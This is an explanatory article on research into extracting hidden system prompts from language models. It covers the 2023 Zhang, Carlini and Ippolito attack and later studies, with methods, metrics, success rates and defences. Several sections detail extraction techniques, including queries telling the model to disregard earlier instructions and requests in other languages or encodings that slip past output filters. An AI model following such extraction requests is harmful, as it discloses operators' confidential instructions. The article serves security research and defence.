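# Extracting hidden system prompts from language models: the study by Yiming Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Daphne Ippolito

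## What is a hidden system prompt, and how did the authors try to recover one?

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator of a language-model product places before the user's message to steer the model. A language model continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the same model can act as a translator, a food critic or a help desk, depending on how the text begins. The product sends the system prompt and the user's message to the model together, but the user normally sees only the answer.

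Prompt extraction means recovering a hidden prompt by querying the product that uses it. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), Yiming Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Daphne Ippolito set out to measure how often this works for someone with only an ordinary user's access. Zhang was then at Carnegie Mellon University, Carlini at Google DeepMind, and Ippolito at both.

The paper first went online in July 2023 as *Prompts Should not be Seen as Secrets* and was later retitled to describe the attack. The current version includes experiments from March 2024, and the paper appeared later that year at the first Conference on Language Modeling (COLM).

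### What firms were hiding, and why

Many system prompts are mundane. The one for Anthropic's Claude 3, a version of which is public, contained the model's name and knowledge cutoff, the date, and instructions to answer simple questions briefly and hard ones more fully. The text that Zhang and colleagues extracted from Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, suggests that its prompt was much longer. That text had sections on tools, tone, formatting, limitations and safety, and an instruction not to discuss the rules.

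Companies had a commercial reason to keep their prompts secret in 2023. Training a large model is expensive, so many firms built products on models that others could also use, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 2. In a simple product, the prompt could be most of what the company owned. Zhang and colleagues wrote that someone who has the prompt can essentially replicate the product's behaviour. That is plausible for a product that adds little to GPT-4 besides a prompt, but less so for a service that also draws on private data or its own software. People also bought and sold prompts on sites such as PromptBase.

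Papers published since 2023 still give commercial reasons for hiding prompts, along with others. *Stealing Secret Prompts With 3× Accuracy* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) lists both security and trade secrets among providers' reasons for adding hidden messages. *ProxyPrompt* (2026), which proposes a defence against extraction, cites the testing and expertise that a good prompt takes, and the sensitive information or filtering criteria it may contain.

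People were extracting prompts before anyone measured the practice. A Twitter user claimed to have found the prompts of both Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant. People who make such claims rarely have the ground truth, the real prompt, to check their guess against. Language models are good at writing text that looks like a system prompt, so a screenshot of plausible rules might show the real prompt, a garbled copy of it or an invention. An outsider has no direct way to tell which.

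Zhang and colleagues got around this by using prompts whose text they already knew. They put each prompt behind a simulated service, attacked the service and compared the result with the original.

### What the attacker may do

Prompt extraction is a form of prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions in a user's message, or in a document it reads, instead of the operator's instructions. In prompt extraction, the attacker only sends messages, and the injected instruction asks for the text that came before it. The programmer Simon Willison wrote about prompt injection attacks on GPT-3 in September 2022. These attacks are possible because the model receives the operator's instructions and the user's words as one run of text. Some models receive the two joined together with nothing to separate them. Others, including GPT-4 and Llama-2-chat, receive special markers showing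 where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins. The markers in principle give these models enough information to tell the two apart, but they did not stop the attack.

Security researchers usually begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants and can do. Here the target is a service f_p with a secret prompt p. When a user sends a query q, the service returns

f_p(q) = LM(p, q)

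where LM(p, q) is the language model's output for the prompt and the query together. The attacker sends k attack queries, a_1 to a_k, and works the answers up into a single guess g:

g = reconstruct(f_p(a_1), …, f_p(a_k))

The function "reconstruct" stands for any processing of the returned text that the attacker cares to do.

Zhang and colleagues limit the attacker to about 100 queries (k), since real services charge for queries and limit their rate. The service resets after every query, so the attacker cannot build up an attack over a long conversation. In this 2023 threat model, the attacker sees only the text of the model's answers, not its weights, its design or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, so the prompt has to appear in an answer. Nazir and colleagues later used those probabilities to infer prompts that the model never repeats, a different technique called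 inversion.

A determined attacker could send far more queries than these limits allow and tailor them to one product, so Zhang and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve.

### When does a guess count as correct?

The stricter of the paper's two measures is exact match. A guess passes if every sentence of the real prompt appears in it word for word:

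exact-match(p, g) = 1 if every sentence s of p is a substring of g, and 0 otherwise

Checking for the prompt sentence by sentence, rather than as one block, allows for changes that chat models often make when they repeat text. They often add an opening such as "Sure, here are" or turn a paragraph into a numbered list. These changes hide nothing from a reader, but either one could make a comparison of the whole block fail.

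Exact match still fails a guess over a stray capital letter or a missing space. Zhang and colleagues therefore added approximate match, which requires at least 90% of the real prompt's tokens to appear in the guess in the same order:

approx-match(p, g) = 1 if |LCS(tokens(p), tokens(g))| / |tokens(p)| ≥ 90%, and 0 otherwise

LCS, the longest common subsequence, is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The bars denote the number of tokens. The fraction is the share of the prompt that has leaked, known in text summarisation research as ROUGE-L recall.

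In one of the paper's examples, a guess counts as an approximate match even though it gets an instruction slightly wrong. The real prompt tells the model that it will receive a number between 0 and 1, and that it should classify the number as "Good" if it is "greater than or equal to 0.5" and otherwise print "Bad". The guess is the same except that it has "greater than 0.5". The prompt has 33 tokens, leaving out punctuation and counting 0.5 as two tokens. The guess keeps 30 of them in order, or 90.9%, and lacks only "or", "equal" and "to". It isn't an exact match because it doesn't contain the prompt's second sentence word for word.

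But the guessed prompt changes the rule. Given exactly 0.5, the real prompt calls for "Good" and the guessed one for "Bad". A competitor copying the product might never notice, but someone who wanted to know the company's actual rule would have the wrong answer and couldn't tell from a score above 90%. The measure gives small words such as "not", "or" and "except" the same weight as any others, though they carry much of an instruction's meaning.

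Adding text to a guess also doesn't lower its score. Another guess scores 90.7% even though it includes an invented instruction to write a program. A third reaches exactly 90%, or 18 tokens out of 20, apparently because the word "in" from the model's opening remark matches the "In" that begins the real prompt. Without that coincidence, it would have scored 85% and failed. Zhang and colleagues chose these examples at random from guesses near the threshold, so they show borderline cases, not typical successes. A guess can also count as an exact match if it contains every sentence of the real prompt plus several invented ones.

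### The attack, from query to guess

The attack starts with five handwritten queries that ask the model in different ways to repeat what it has seen. One is a plain question, another is a plain request, and a third adds an order to disregard earlier instructions. The other two imitate a conversation already under way, for instance one in which the assistant has refused and the user politely tries again. None of the queries contains code or relies on knowledge of the target. These five alone extracted most of the prompts in the development set, which Zhang and colleagues used to build the attack and kept separate from the final tests.

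Next they had GPT-4 paraphrase the five queries into 100 more, for a total of 105. Running all 105 against one prompt cost less than $1 on GPT-4. That adds up over thousands of prompts, so they attacked GPT-4 with only the 15 queries that had done best on the development set. The GPT-4 results come from a smaller attack than the results for the other models.

The attacker now has up to 105 candidate texts and has to pick one. Some may be the prompt, while others may be refusals, fragments, attempts to carry out the hidden task, or text the model made up. The researchers could compare each candidate with the true prompt, but a real attacker doesn't have it, so the attack has to choose without it.

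Zhang and colleagues checked whether separate attempts to extract a prompt returned the same text, since matching text is more likely to be genuine. Suppose two differently worded queries both return the same forty-word instruction about grading essays. The model probably copied the instruction from its prompt, because there are a vast number of plausible instructions it could make up, and it is unlikely to make up the same one twice.

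The reset after each query keeps an invention in one answer from influencing the next. The queries also need varied wording because the main experiments assume a service in which the model always picks its most probable next token. Such a service always gives the same answer to the same query, so asking one question a hundred times would provide no more evidence than asking it once. Even with these precautions, the attempts can still agree on a wrong text if the model drops the same opening sentence or falls back on the same stock phrase every time.

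To turn agreement into a number, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model. They used DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than GPT-4 that suits scoring text better than writing it. The training went as follows:

1. They took the extractions that the attack queries had produced for one development prompt, shuffled them and joined them into a single text with separators in between.
2. DeBERTa had to predict what share of the real prompt's tokens the first extraction in the row contained. The others were there as context. Since the experimenters knew the real prompt, they could work out the right answer and train the model to reduce the squared error of its prediction.
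3. They repeated this over 16,000 training examples, many of them different shufflings of the same extractions.

At the time of an attack the real prompt is unknown, but the trained estimator no longer needs it. For a candidate e_i, it predicts the share of the prompt leaked in e_i, given the other extractions. The order of those others ought to make no difference, but a model that reads text in sequence can be sensitive to it, so Zhang and colleagues averaged the prediction over eight random orderings. In their notation,

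P(e_i) = E_π[ f(e_i | π(e_{j≠i})) ]

where f is DeBERTa's prediction, π is an ordering of the other extractions, and E_π is the average over orderings. The attack returns the candidate with the highest P as its guess, together with the value of P as a statement of confidence. It does not stitch a prompt together from the best parts of several answers. Zhang and colleagues note that one could, but found that picking a single candidate worked well enough.

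P is, strictly, a predicted share of leaked tokens, but the paper treats it as the probability that the extraction succeeded. The two can differ, since a candidate certain to contain 85% of the prompt would score 0.85 but have no chance of passing as an approximate match. The experiments test whether a high P goes with success in practice.

They also tried a simpler score that needs no trained model. It compares each candidate with every other using BLEU, a measure of shared runs of words from machine translation, and keeps the similarity to the closest one. A good candidate needs only one close match, so a failed attempt doesn't lower its score. Extractions classified as successful by this score were correct about as often as those classified by DeBERTa, but theSimple score missed more of the genuine ones. On one set of prompts hidden behind GPT-4, it identified 53% of the genuine extractions,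 compared with 68% for DeBERTa.

### The prompts they tried to steal

The targets came from three collections, and Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on them with eleven language models.

Unnatural Instructions supplied 500 test prompts. Its compilers showed a language model some human-written tasks and collected the new ones it produced. Like the rule about 0.5, these prompts are typically short, self-contained and precise about the form of the answer.

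Zhang and colleagues report taking another 200 prompts from ShareGPT, a website where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. They treated the user's first message as the secret prompt, which could be as simple as a request for a haiku about a programming language. They left out incomplete conversations and those longer than 256 tokens. The figure of 200 is probably a mistake. With 200 prompts, every success rate would be a multiple of 0.5 percentage points, but the paper reports rates such as 72.4% and 87.6% for this set. All its ShareGPT rates are consistent with a set of 500 prompts.

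The last collection, Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts, is a curated list of 153 detailed instructions that tell the model to play a role, such as a food critic or a Python interpreter. Of the three collections, it is the closest to the system prompts of real products. It is also the fairest test of whether the attack works on new kinds of prompt, because the researchers used none of its prompts to choose the best queries or train DeBERTa. The development set held 200 prompts from each of the other two collections and none from this one.

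## How many prompts did the attack recover, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

The attack recovered most of the hidden prompts from every model that Zhang and colleagues tried. Nine of the eleven models descended from Meta's Llama: Alpaca-7B, five versions of Vicuna and three of Llama-2-chat. The "7B" means that the model has seven billion parameters, the values that training adjusts. The other two were the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results show how models behaved that year.

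Here are five of the eleven, including the lowest and highest rates. Each average gives the three collections of prompts equal weight.

| Model | Attack queries per prompt | Average approximate match |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 105 | 67.9% |
| GPT-4 | 15 | 86.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 105 | 87.5% |
| Vicuna-1.3-33B | 105 | 93.5% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 105 | 95.2% |

If the real prompt turned up in an answer that the attack passed over, that counts as a miss.

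Exact-match rates were lower, and four guesses that the researchers drew at random from the attack on GPT-4 show how the two measures differ. Two contained every sentence of the real prompt. A third had "You are given" where the prompt had "You are provided with", so it passed only as an approximate match, with 95% of the tokens. In the fourth, GPT-4 tried to carry out the hidden task, which was to identify the speaker in a text, and asked for the text. That guess contained 22% of the prompt's tokens and counts as a failure, although a reader would have learned from it what the task was.

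### Why a separate slot did not protect the prompt

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the researchers put the secret prompt in the system message, which these models reserve for the operator. The attack still recovered most of the prompts. It had the highest success rate against Llama-2-chat-70B, whose input format also separates the system prompt from the user's text.

The slot marks who wrote which words, but it doesn't stop the model from repeating the operator's. The model needs the whole prompt to follow its instructions, so the prompt is available to it while it writes the answer. To keep the prompt private, the model would have to treat a request to repeat it differently from a request to repeat anything else, and nothing in these tests instructed it to. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this weakness to the same training that makes chat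 models useful, which teaches them to do precisely what a user asks.

In *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared three successful extractions with three failures by examining attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it produces the next one. In the successes, a few parts of the network strongly linked each token of the prompt to the token that came next in the output. In the failures, those links were close to zero beyond the first two layers. This pattern fits a model that copies its prompt in order rather than reconstructing it from a general sense of the task, but six cases are too few to settle the mechanism.

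### Could the attacker tell a good guess from a bad one?

The researchers accepted a guess as genuine if the DeBERTa estimator scored it above 90%. Precision, the share of accepted guesses that matched the prompt, was above 90% except on Alpaca-7B, where it was 80%.

High precision is easier to reach when most guesses are already right. An attacker who accepted every guess from Llama-2-chat-70B without checking would have been right 95.2% of the time. Alpaca-7B is a harder test because about a third of its guesses were wrong. The estimator helped there, but one in five of the guesses it accepted was still wrong. An attacker facing an unknown product doesn't know which of these situations applies.

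### Random sampling and longer prompts

Unlike the simulated services in the main tests, many real products pick each token at random, choosing more probable tokens more often. This sampling makes answers more varied and could introduce errors into a word-for-word copy. The researchers repeated the attack on three models with sampling at a temperature of 1, which draws tokens according to the model's own probabilities. The table gives the approximate-match rate without sampling and then with it.

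| Model | Unnatural Instructions | ShareGPT | Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 53.6% → 53.8% | 72.4% → 61.2% | 77.8% → 75.2% |
| Vicuna-1.3-33B | 97.8% → 92.4% | 85.4% → 73.6% | 97.4% → 96.1% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 99.8% → 99.6% | 91.8% → 92.0% | 94.1% → 93.5% |

Two of the nine rates, both on ShareGPT prompts, fell by more than 11 percentage points. The others fell by a few points or barely changed. Llama-2-chat-70B was almost unaffected, probably because a model that gives nearly all the probability to one next word while copying will pick the same word either way.

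Prompt length seemed to matter even less. Across all models and collections, the correlation between a prompt's length and the share of its tokens that leaked was −0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no straight-line relationship. The researchers had enough data, thousands of extractions, to distinguish this from zero, but length explains only about half a percent of the variation in the share leaked.

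The test included too few long prompts to show whether that finding applies to them. Liang and colleagues tried prompts of 16 to 1,024 tokens on two small models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5B, and found that longer ones were clearly harder to recover whole. For most ordinary-language prompts of 256 to 1,024 tokens, complete recovery was close to zero.

Fragments were easier to recover than whole prompts. When Liang and colleagues attacked hidden prompts averaging 663 tokens on Llama-2-7B, they recovered a run of twelve tokens nearly every time. The measure partly explains this, because a long prompt contains more such runs to match. Still, if a company is worried about one sensitive sentence, an attacker's failure to get the rest of the prompt offers little protection. Liang and colleagues also found that descriptions of software tools, written in a rigid data format, were easier to recover whole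 than plain instructions of similar length. Product prompts often contain such descriptions.

### Do abler models leak more?

In the first version of the paper, Zhang and Ippolito suggested that the attack recovered the fewest prompts from Vicuna-13B, out of three models, because it was smaller and less capable. This seems plausible, since repeating a paragraph word for word takes some ability, and a weak model may garble the text or misinterpret the request.

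The final paper compared the eleven models' extraction rates with their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The correlation was 0.28, which can't be distinguished from zero with only eleven models. If ability and leakage were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about 40% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.38 to 0.75, so the relationship could be strongly positive or moderately negative. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because the calculation treats the models as independent and nine of them come from one family.

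GPT-4's place in the comparison has a problem of its own: with only 15 queries per prompt, the attack had fewer chances to succeed. One can't read the gap between its 86.0% and GPT-3.5's 87.5% as a difference between the models. (The passage on capability gives GPT-4 an average of 83.5% instead, probably because it pools all the prompts, which lets the larger collections count for more.)

The paper's first version compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more fairly, because it used the same five queries on both. It also used a looser measure, which counted a success if any of the five answers came close to the prompt. By that measure, the attack recovered 89.0% of prompts from GPT-3.5, 81.9% from GPT-4 and 73.1% from Vicuna-13B. GPT-4, the more capable of the two OpenAI models, more often carried out the task in its prompt instead of responding to the attack.

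Later results are also mixed. Liang and colleagues found that leakage rose with size in Pythia, a set of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters that share their training text and differ only in size. This is a cleaner test than comparing different firms' products, but the Pythia models were not trained specifically to follow instructions, and even the largest was much smaller than GPT-4. In contrast, *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* found that the text recovered from GPT-4.1 was slightly less similar to the real prompt than the text recovered from GPT-4.

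These results could all be right. A very small model may leak little because it copies badly. Once a model can copy well, leakage may depend more on how its developer trained it to respond to requests for its prompt, which an exam score doesn't measure.

### Working out which model a service uses

A stolen prompt is more useful to a copycat who also knows which model it was written for. Zhang and colleagues found a simple way to guess. They gave the recovered prompt g to each candidate model, collected its answers, and compared them with answers from the service. The best candidate is

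m* = argmax_m E_{s′∼m(g)}[ROUGE-L(s, s′)]

Here s is a set of 20 answers from the service, s′ is an answer from candidate m when it runs on the guessed prompt, and E is an average over such answers. ROUGE-L is the overlap measure behind approximate match. The version used here, the F-score, also penalizes extra text. "Argmax" means the attacker picks the candidate with the highest average.

The researchers built 60 simulated services by pairing each of six models with ten prompts. The method identified the right model in 43 of the 60 cases (71.7%), compared with about 10 for random guessing. However, the true model was always among the six candidates. A company might use a model the attacker hasn't considered, or one it has trained further on its own data, and the method would still return one of its candidates.

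### What the simulated services left out

In the controlled tests, no prompt told the model to keep its instructions private and no filter checked the answers, so the rates are for services whose operators had made no effort to stop extraction. The services also always placed the user's words after the whole prompt. This is common, but an operator can instead insert them partway through the instructions, which Zhang and colleagues expected to make extraction harder.

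The study's fixed list of queries understates what an attacker could recover, since a person attacking one product could adapt to its refusals. The rates are a fair guide to what a cheap, automatic attack could do to an unguarded service with a short prompt in 2023. For a guarded product with a long prompt, the tests on real products are the relevant evidence.

### Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Bard

In late 2023 the researchers tried the attack on three public products: Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Some of these services might block an answer that repeated the English prompt, so the researchers asked for the prompt in other languages. They then translated the answers into English with Google Translate and compared them. With no published originals to check against, they took agreement between versions obtained through different languages as a sign that the text was real.

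Bing Chat was the best guarded. Besides the rule against discussing its instructions, it probably had an output filter, since the same attack failed in English. The attack produced long texts when run through Finnish, Japanese, Arabic and Chinese, and these largely agreed. The Finnish one includes the names of particular search and drawing tools, descriptions of their inputs, and even instructions for writing a dollar sign. A model is unlikely to produce the same long list of invented details four times. The exact words are much less certain. One heading came back from Japanese as "I'm in Microsoft Bing chat mode" and from Finnish as "I am Bing's chat status".

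ChatGPT's recovered prompt was only a few lines long. The German, Korean, Portuguese and Chinese versions all named the GPT-3.5 architecture, a knowledge cutoff of January 2022 and a current date of 1 November 2023. The date is better evidence than the agreement between versions that the recovered text is real. A model can't have learned that date from training data that ended in early 2022, so it must have got it from text supplied during the conversation.

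The evidence that the attack recovered Bard's prompt is weaker. All four versions describe a large language model from Google that can write, translate and answer questions, but they differ on much else. The German version ends with a request for feedback, the Spanish and French ones promise to follow instructions thoughtfully, and the Dutch one mentions supporting answers with sources. The agreement between the versions suggests a common source, but that source could be Bard's training rather than a system prompt.

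### Claude 3, where there was something to compare

The researchers could check their extraction from Claude 3 against the real prompt, which is rarely possible with a commercial model. In early March 2024 Amanda Askell of Anthropic posted the model's system prompt online and explained it line by line. Carrigan (2024) reproduces the post in *What makes Claude Claude?*. The prompt ends by telling Claude not to mention this information unless it is relevant. The line was there to stop Claude from bringing up its prompt at every opportunity. Askell wrote that it wasn't meant to keep the prompt secret, because "we know it's trivial to extract the system prompt". The test on Claude 3 therefore measured the accuracy of the extraction and provides little evidence of how well a defence would hold.

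On 13 March, Zhang and colleagues extracted a prompt from Claude 3 Sonnet through Spanish, French and Portuguese. The three results agreed closely, apart from slips such as giving the same instruction as "You should", "They should" and "He should". Much of the text matched what Askell had posted, but it lacked three of her sentences, one about helping with tasks that express widely held views, one about stereotyping and one about controversial topics. It also included a sentence that wasn't in Askell's version, which told Claude that it couldn't open web links or videos.

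The extra sentence was really in the prompt. Willison quotes Alex Albert of Anthropic, who said the company added it in mid-March to stop Claude from thinking it could open links. Someone who trusted the older posted prompt over the extraction would have wrongly concluded that the sentence was made up.

The three missing sentences are harder to explain. Claude might have left them out every time, in all three languages, or Sonnet's prompt might not have contained them, in which case the extraction could have been complete. Prompts that Anthropic published later, in *System Prompts*, suggest the second possibility. They include July 2024 versions for two other models in the family, Opus 3 and Haiku 3. The Opus prompt has all three sentences, but the Haiku prompt has none of them. Haiku's sentence about the knowledge cutoff is also almost identical to the one extracted from Sonnet, while Askell's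 version is worded differently. So Anthropic was giving different models different prompts by July, and Sonnet may already have had its own in March, though the July prompts can't prove that.

Matching answers in more languages would have made it even less likely that Claude was making the text up, but they could not have shown whether the recovered prompt was complete. If Claude omitted the same sentence every time, the answers would look the same as if that sentence had never been in the prompt.

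Published prompts also have limits as a check on extracted ones. For its current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, so an accurate extraction from one of those chats could differ from the published prompt.

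## Can a system prompt be kept hidden?

A company can try to protect a prompt by telling the model not to repeat it, or by checking each answer and blocking any that contains it. Zhang and colleagues tested the second approach with a filter that returned a blank whenever an answer shared any five consecutive words with the prompt.

The filter cut the original attack's success rate to 0% on Vicuna-13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because that attack works only if the model writes the prompt out word for word.

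The researchers then asked three models for the text in two altered forms that the attacker could convert back. One form broke up the runs of consecutive words, and the other used a simple cipher. The table gives the average approximate-match rate across the three collections of prompts.

| Model | Original attack, no filter | Altered-text attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 67.9% | 0.1% |
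| Vicuna-1.3-33B | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 95.2% | 72.3% |

None of the three models could use the cipher reliably, so most of the successes came from the other alteration.

### Why a filter misses altered text

The filter looks for particular strings of words, but a capable model can express the same instructions in a vast number of other ways. An operator can program the filter to undo known alterations, but has to think of each one before an attacker does. Models that can alter text in more ways give attackers more options. Zhang and colleagues pointed to evidence that GPT-4 could read and write a common text encoding, and thought it implausible that any filter could prevent extraction as models improved.

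Ippolito, Carlini and six colleagues had already made a similar argument about training data in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2023). They argued that it isn't enough to stop a model from reproducing memorised text word for word, because it can still leak the same content in a slightly different form.

The argument is stronger than the 2023 experiment behind it. The three models differ in family and training as well as size, and Alpaca was the worst at copying even without a filter. Zhang and colleagues could have isolated the effect of size by comparing the three versions of Llama-2-chat already in the study. They also didn't report results for the altered-text attack on GPT-4, the most capable model they had.

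Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, tested the filter more cleanly, because they changed the request while keeping the model the same. They put the five-word filter on three newer OpenAI models and sent 59 attack queries from Raccoon, a public benchmark, first as written and then with a demand for the answer in another language. A separate language model judged whether each answer conveyed the full meaning of the system prompt. The table shows the average share of queries that succeeded, without the filter and then with it, on 30 system prompts written to resemble those of real applications.

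| Model | Queries as written | Answer in another language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 42% → 18% | 35% → 32% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% → 3% | 59% → 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% → 5% | 17% → 11% |

Translation removed most of the filter's benefit on all three models. The filter looks for copied phrases, and it was fairly weak on GPT-5-mini even without translation, probably because this model tends to paraphrase. Only 2% of the model's unfiltered answers were approximate matches, although 42% conveyed the prompt's meaning.

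These rates are averages over single queries, so they aren't comparable with the 2023 rates, which are based on the best guess from a set of queries.

The filter may also block legitimate answers. If a shop's prompt contains its refund policy, a customer who asks about refunds could get an empty reply. Neither study reports how often this happens.

### Working out the prompt from ordinary answers

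An attacker can infer a prompt from a model's answers to harmless questions, without asking for the prompt itself. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) do this in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*. (The first author is Collin Zhang of Cornell University, not Yiming Zhang.) Their method, output2prompt, collects 64 short answers to four ordinary requests, such as asking the model to describe itself or suggest questions to ask it. A second language model, trained on 25,000 synthetic prompts and the answers they led to, then writes the prompt that probably produced those answers. The answers don't have to contain any line of the prompt, so an output filter has nothing to block.

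The reconstructed prompt may share few words with the original. To compare their meanings, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the two lists were, using a score called cosine similarity. On 29 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where people share customised versions of ChatGPT, the average similarity was 89.9 out of 100, while the score for shared runs of words was only 6.4. GPT-4o rated 19 of the 29 reconstructions as likely to produce outputs similar to those of the real prompt.

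That could be good enough for someone who wants to copy a product, but the method can't recover a rule that never affects the answers it uses. Collin Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as a historian until the user enters a certain word, and then as a technology forecaster. Unless someone enters that word, the reconstruction will describe only the historian.

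Attackers can also use next-token probabilities, as Nazir and colleagues did. When tested on short prompts given to Llama-2-chat-7B, an earlier method that uses these probabilities recovered 26.6% of them exactly, while output2prompt, which uses only the model's answers, recovered 21.1%. A company can withhold the probabilities but still has to show users the answers for its product to work.

### Does it help to tell the model to keep the prompt secret?

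In 2023, the main evidence against relying on instructions to keep a prompt hidden was Bing Chat, whose prompt leaked despite a rule against discussing it. Researchers have since tested such instructions on prompts whose text they knew.

In *Just Ask* (posted in January 2026 and revised in June), Zheng, Wu and colleagues built an AI agent that learns which kinds of request get a particular model to reveal its system prompt. In one experiment, they gave known prompts to four frontier models and compared the results with no defence, with a one-sentence instruction not to share the prompt, and with a defence of about 2,500 characters that described many kinds of attack and told the model to refuse them. They scored each extracted prompt by its cosine similarity to the real one, with 1 as the maximum.

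| Model | No defence | Short instruction | Detailed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The short instruction lowered the average by 6%, and the detailed defence lowered it by 18%. Three of these models came out in November 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

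It is hard to say how much of the prompts leaked. Any two descriptions of a helpful, cautious AI assistant will be fairly similar, and Zheng and colleagues give no score for a generic guess made without access to the prompt. They also built the "known" prompts from the models' earlier descriptions of themselves, so a model that ignored its prompt and described itself again could get a fairly good score.

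Similarity scores can miss how much of a prompt's detail a defence protects. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) also measured the share of a prompt's key terms that an attack recovered, such as its names, technical vocabulary and rules. Without a defence, their own attack, ExtraHerO, scored 81.4 out of 100 for similarity on GPT-4o and recovered 49.9% of the key terms. When they added an instruction not to reveal the prompt, similarity fell only to 72.6, but the share of key terms recovered fell to 14.6%. Zheng and colleagues' 6% could mask a similar effect.

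The instruction didn't lower output2prompt's scores, which makes sense because the method never asks for the prompt. But output2prompt had recovered only about 1% of the key terms even without the instruction.

Jawad and Brunel reused the attack queries from the 2023 paper and found that a one-sentence instruction helped moderately. On the prompts resembling real applications, it lowered the attacks' average success rate from 42% to 31% on GPT-5-mini, from 34% to 18% on GPT-4.1-mini and from 27% to 14% on GPT-4o-mini. The instruction would discourage a curious user who tries once or twice, but it helps much less against someone who can send a hundred queries and needs only one to work.

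### What does 100% success on 41 models mean?

*Just Ask* also reports a 100% success rate in extracting the prompts of 41 commercial models. The researchers counted an extraction as a success if separate attempts produced similar descriptions, with an average consistency score of at least 0.7. Attempts that agreed on a false description would therefore also count. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would lower the success rate to 46.3%.

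Zheng and colleagues graded the text they extracted and classed only 2% of the extractions (one model, Grok) as verbatim. Another 29% contained detailed rules, and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and generic guidelines about being helpful, harmless and honest.

Many of these models may not have had a hidden prompt. The researchers reached them through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies. Programmers who use a model this way usually write the system prompt themselves, and the paper doesn't show that the providers had added their own.

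Some results are what one would expect if there was nothing to extract. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, which would be odd if they had a prompt naming the right one. One model, from the Chinese company StepFun, gave three different answers depending on how the agent asked. Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles but denied having a document it could quote.

Agreement between extraction attempts doesn't prove that the text is a real prompt either. Yiming Zhang and colleagues checked for matching text, which a model is unlikely to invent twice. But a model can easily give the same general account of itself twice, because it learned that account in training. Zheng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the real prompt. This supports the check when a prompt exists, but doesn't show what agreement means when there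 is none.

The study has better evidence from cases where the real prompt was available for comparison. The prompt extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the one published by its developer, xAI. The agent also scored 0.872 on Google's Gemini CLI and 0.671 on OpenAI's Codex CLI, two programming assistants whose source code is public. So the agent can recover much of a real product's prompt. But a company that publishes its prompt has little reason to defend it, so these cases don't show how well a guarded product would resist extraction.

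A comparison in *Just Ask* includes a method labelled "Zhang et al.", which scored only 0.360 on GPT-4o. This is Collin Zhang's method of inferring prompts from ordinary answers, not the attack by Yiming Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito.

### Longer prompts and less visible output

Li and colleagues argue that older attacks have weakened because services have become more complicated. They tested simple, direct requests on GPT-4o with 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, from role descriptions of about 100 tokens to commercial services' prompts of 4,000 tokens or more. The requests recovered less as the prompts became more complex, and also when the service showed only its final answer and hid the model's reasoning and tool use. Length can't explain the whole decline, since the fourth level also added defences.

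ExtraHerO handles complicated prompts better than older methods because it rebuilds them one part at a time. On the 150 prompts, it recovered an average of 30.9% of the key terms, compared with 20.0% for the best older method. (The undefended figure of 49.9% in the instruction test is higher, perhaps because that test used a different selection of prompts.) Li and colleagues also attacked six agents that operate phones, browsers or computers for users. ExtraHerO recovered between 4% and 77% of their key terms, while the older methods mostly recovered none.

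Complexity therefore seems to protect many details from a simple attack, but fewer from an attack designed to handle it. All these tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so they don't show whether prompts are harder to extract from newer models.

The same study gives an example of how word-overlap scores can mislead. The real prompt instructs an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and generate a summary. One guess instructs the agent to refuse to do all three, yet it scores 84.0 on ROUGE-L. Another guess, which describes the right task in different words, scores 27.3.

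The reversed guess would even pass the 2023 paper's test for an approximate match. It contains 21 of the real prompt's 22 tokens (95%) in the right order and lacks only "should". BERTScore, a more sophisticated measure that compares a language model's numerical representations of the words, also gives the reversed guess the higher score, 96.7 to 86.5.

### Two recent defences

Jawad and Brunel's own defence, PSM, adds a short protective text called a shield to the end of the prompt. A language model writes five candidate shields, the system tests them, and the model then uses the best ones so far to write five more. This continues for up to ten rounds. For a prompt P and a shield S, the search tries to find

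min_S L(P ⊕ S), subject to U(P ⊕ S) ≥ τ

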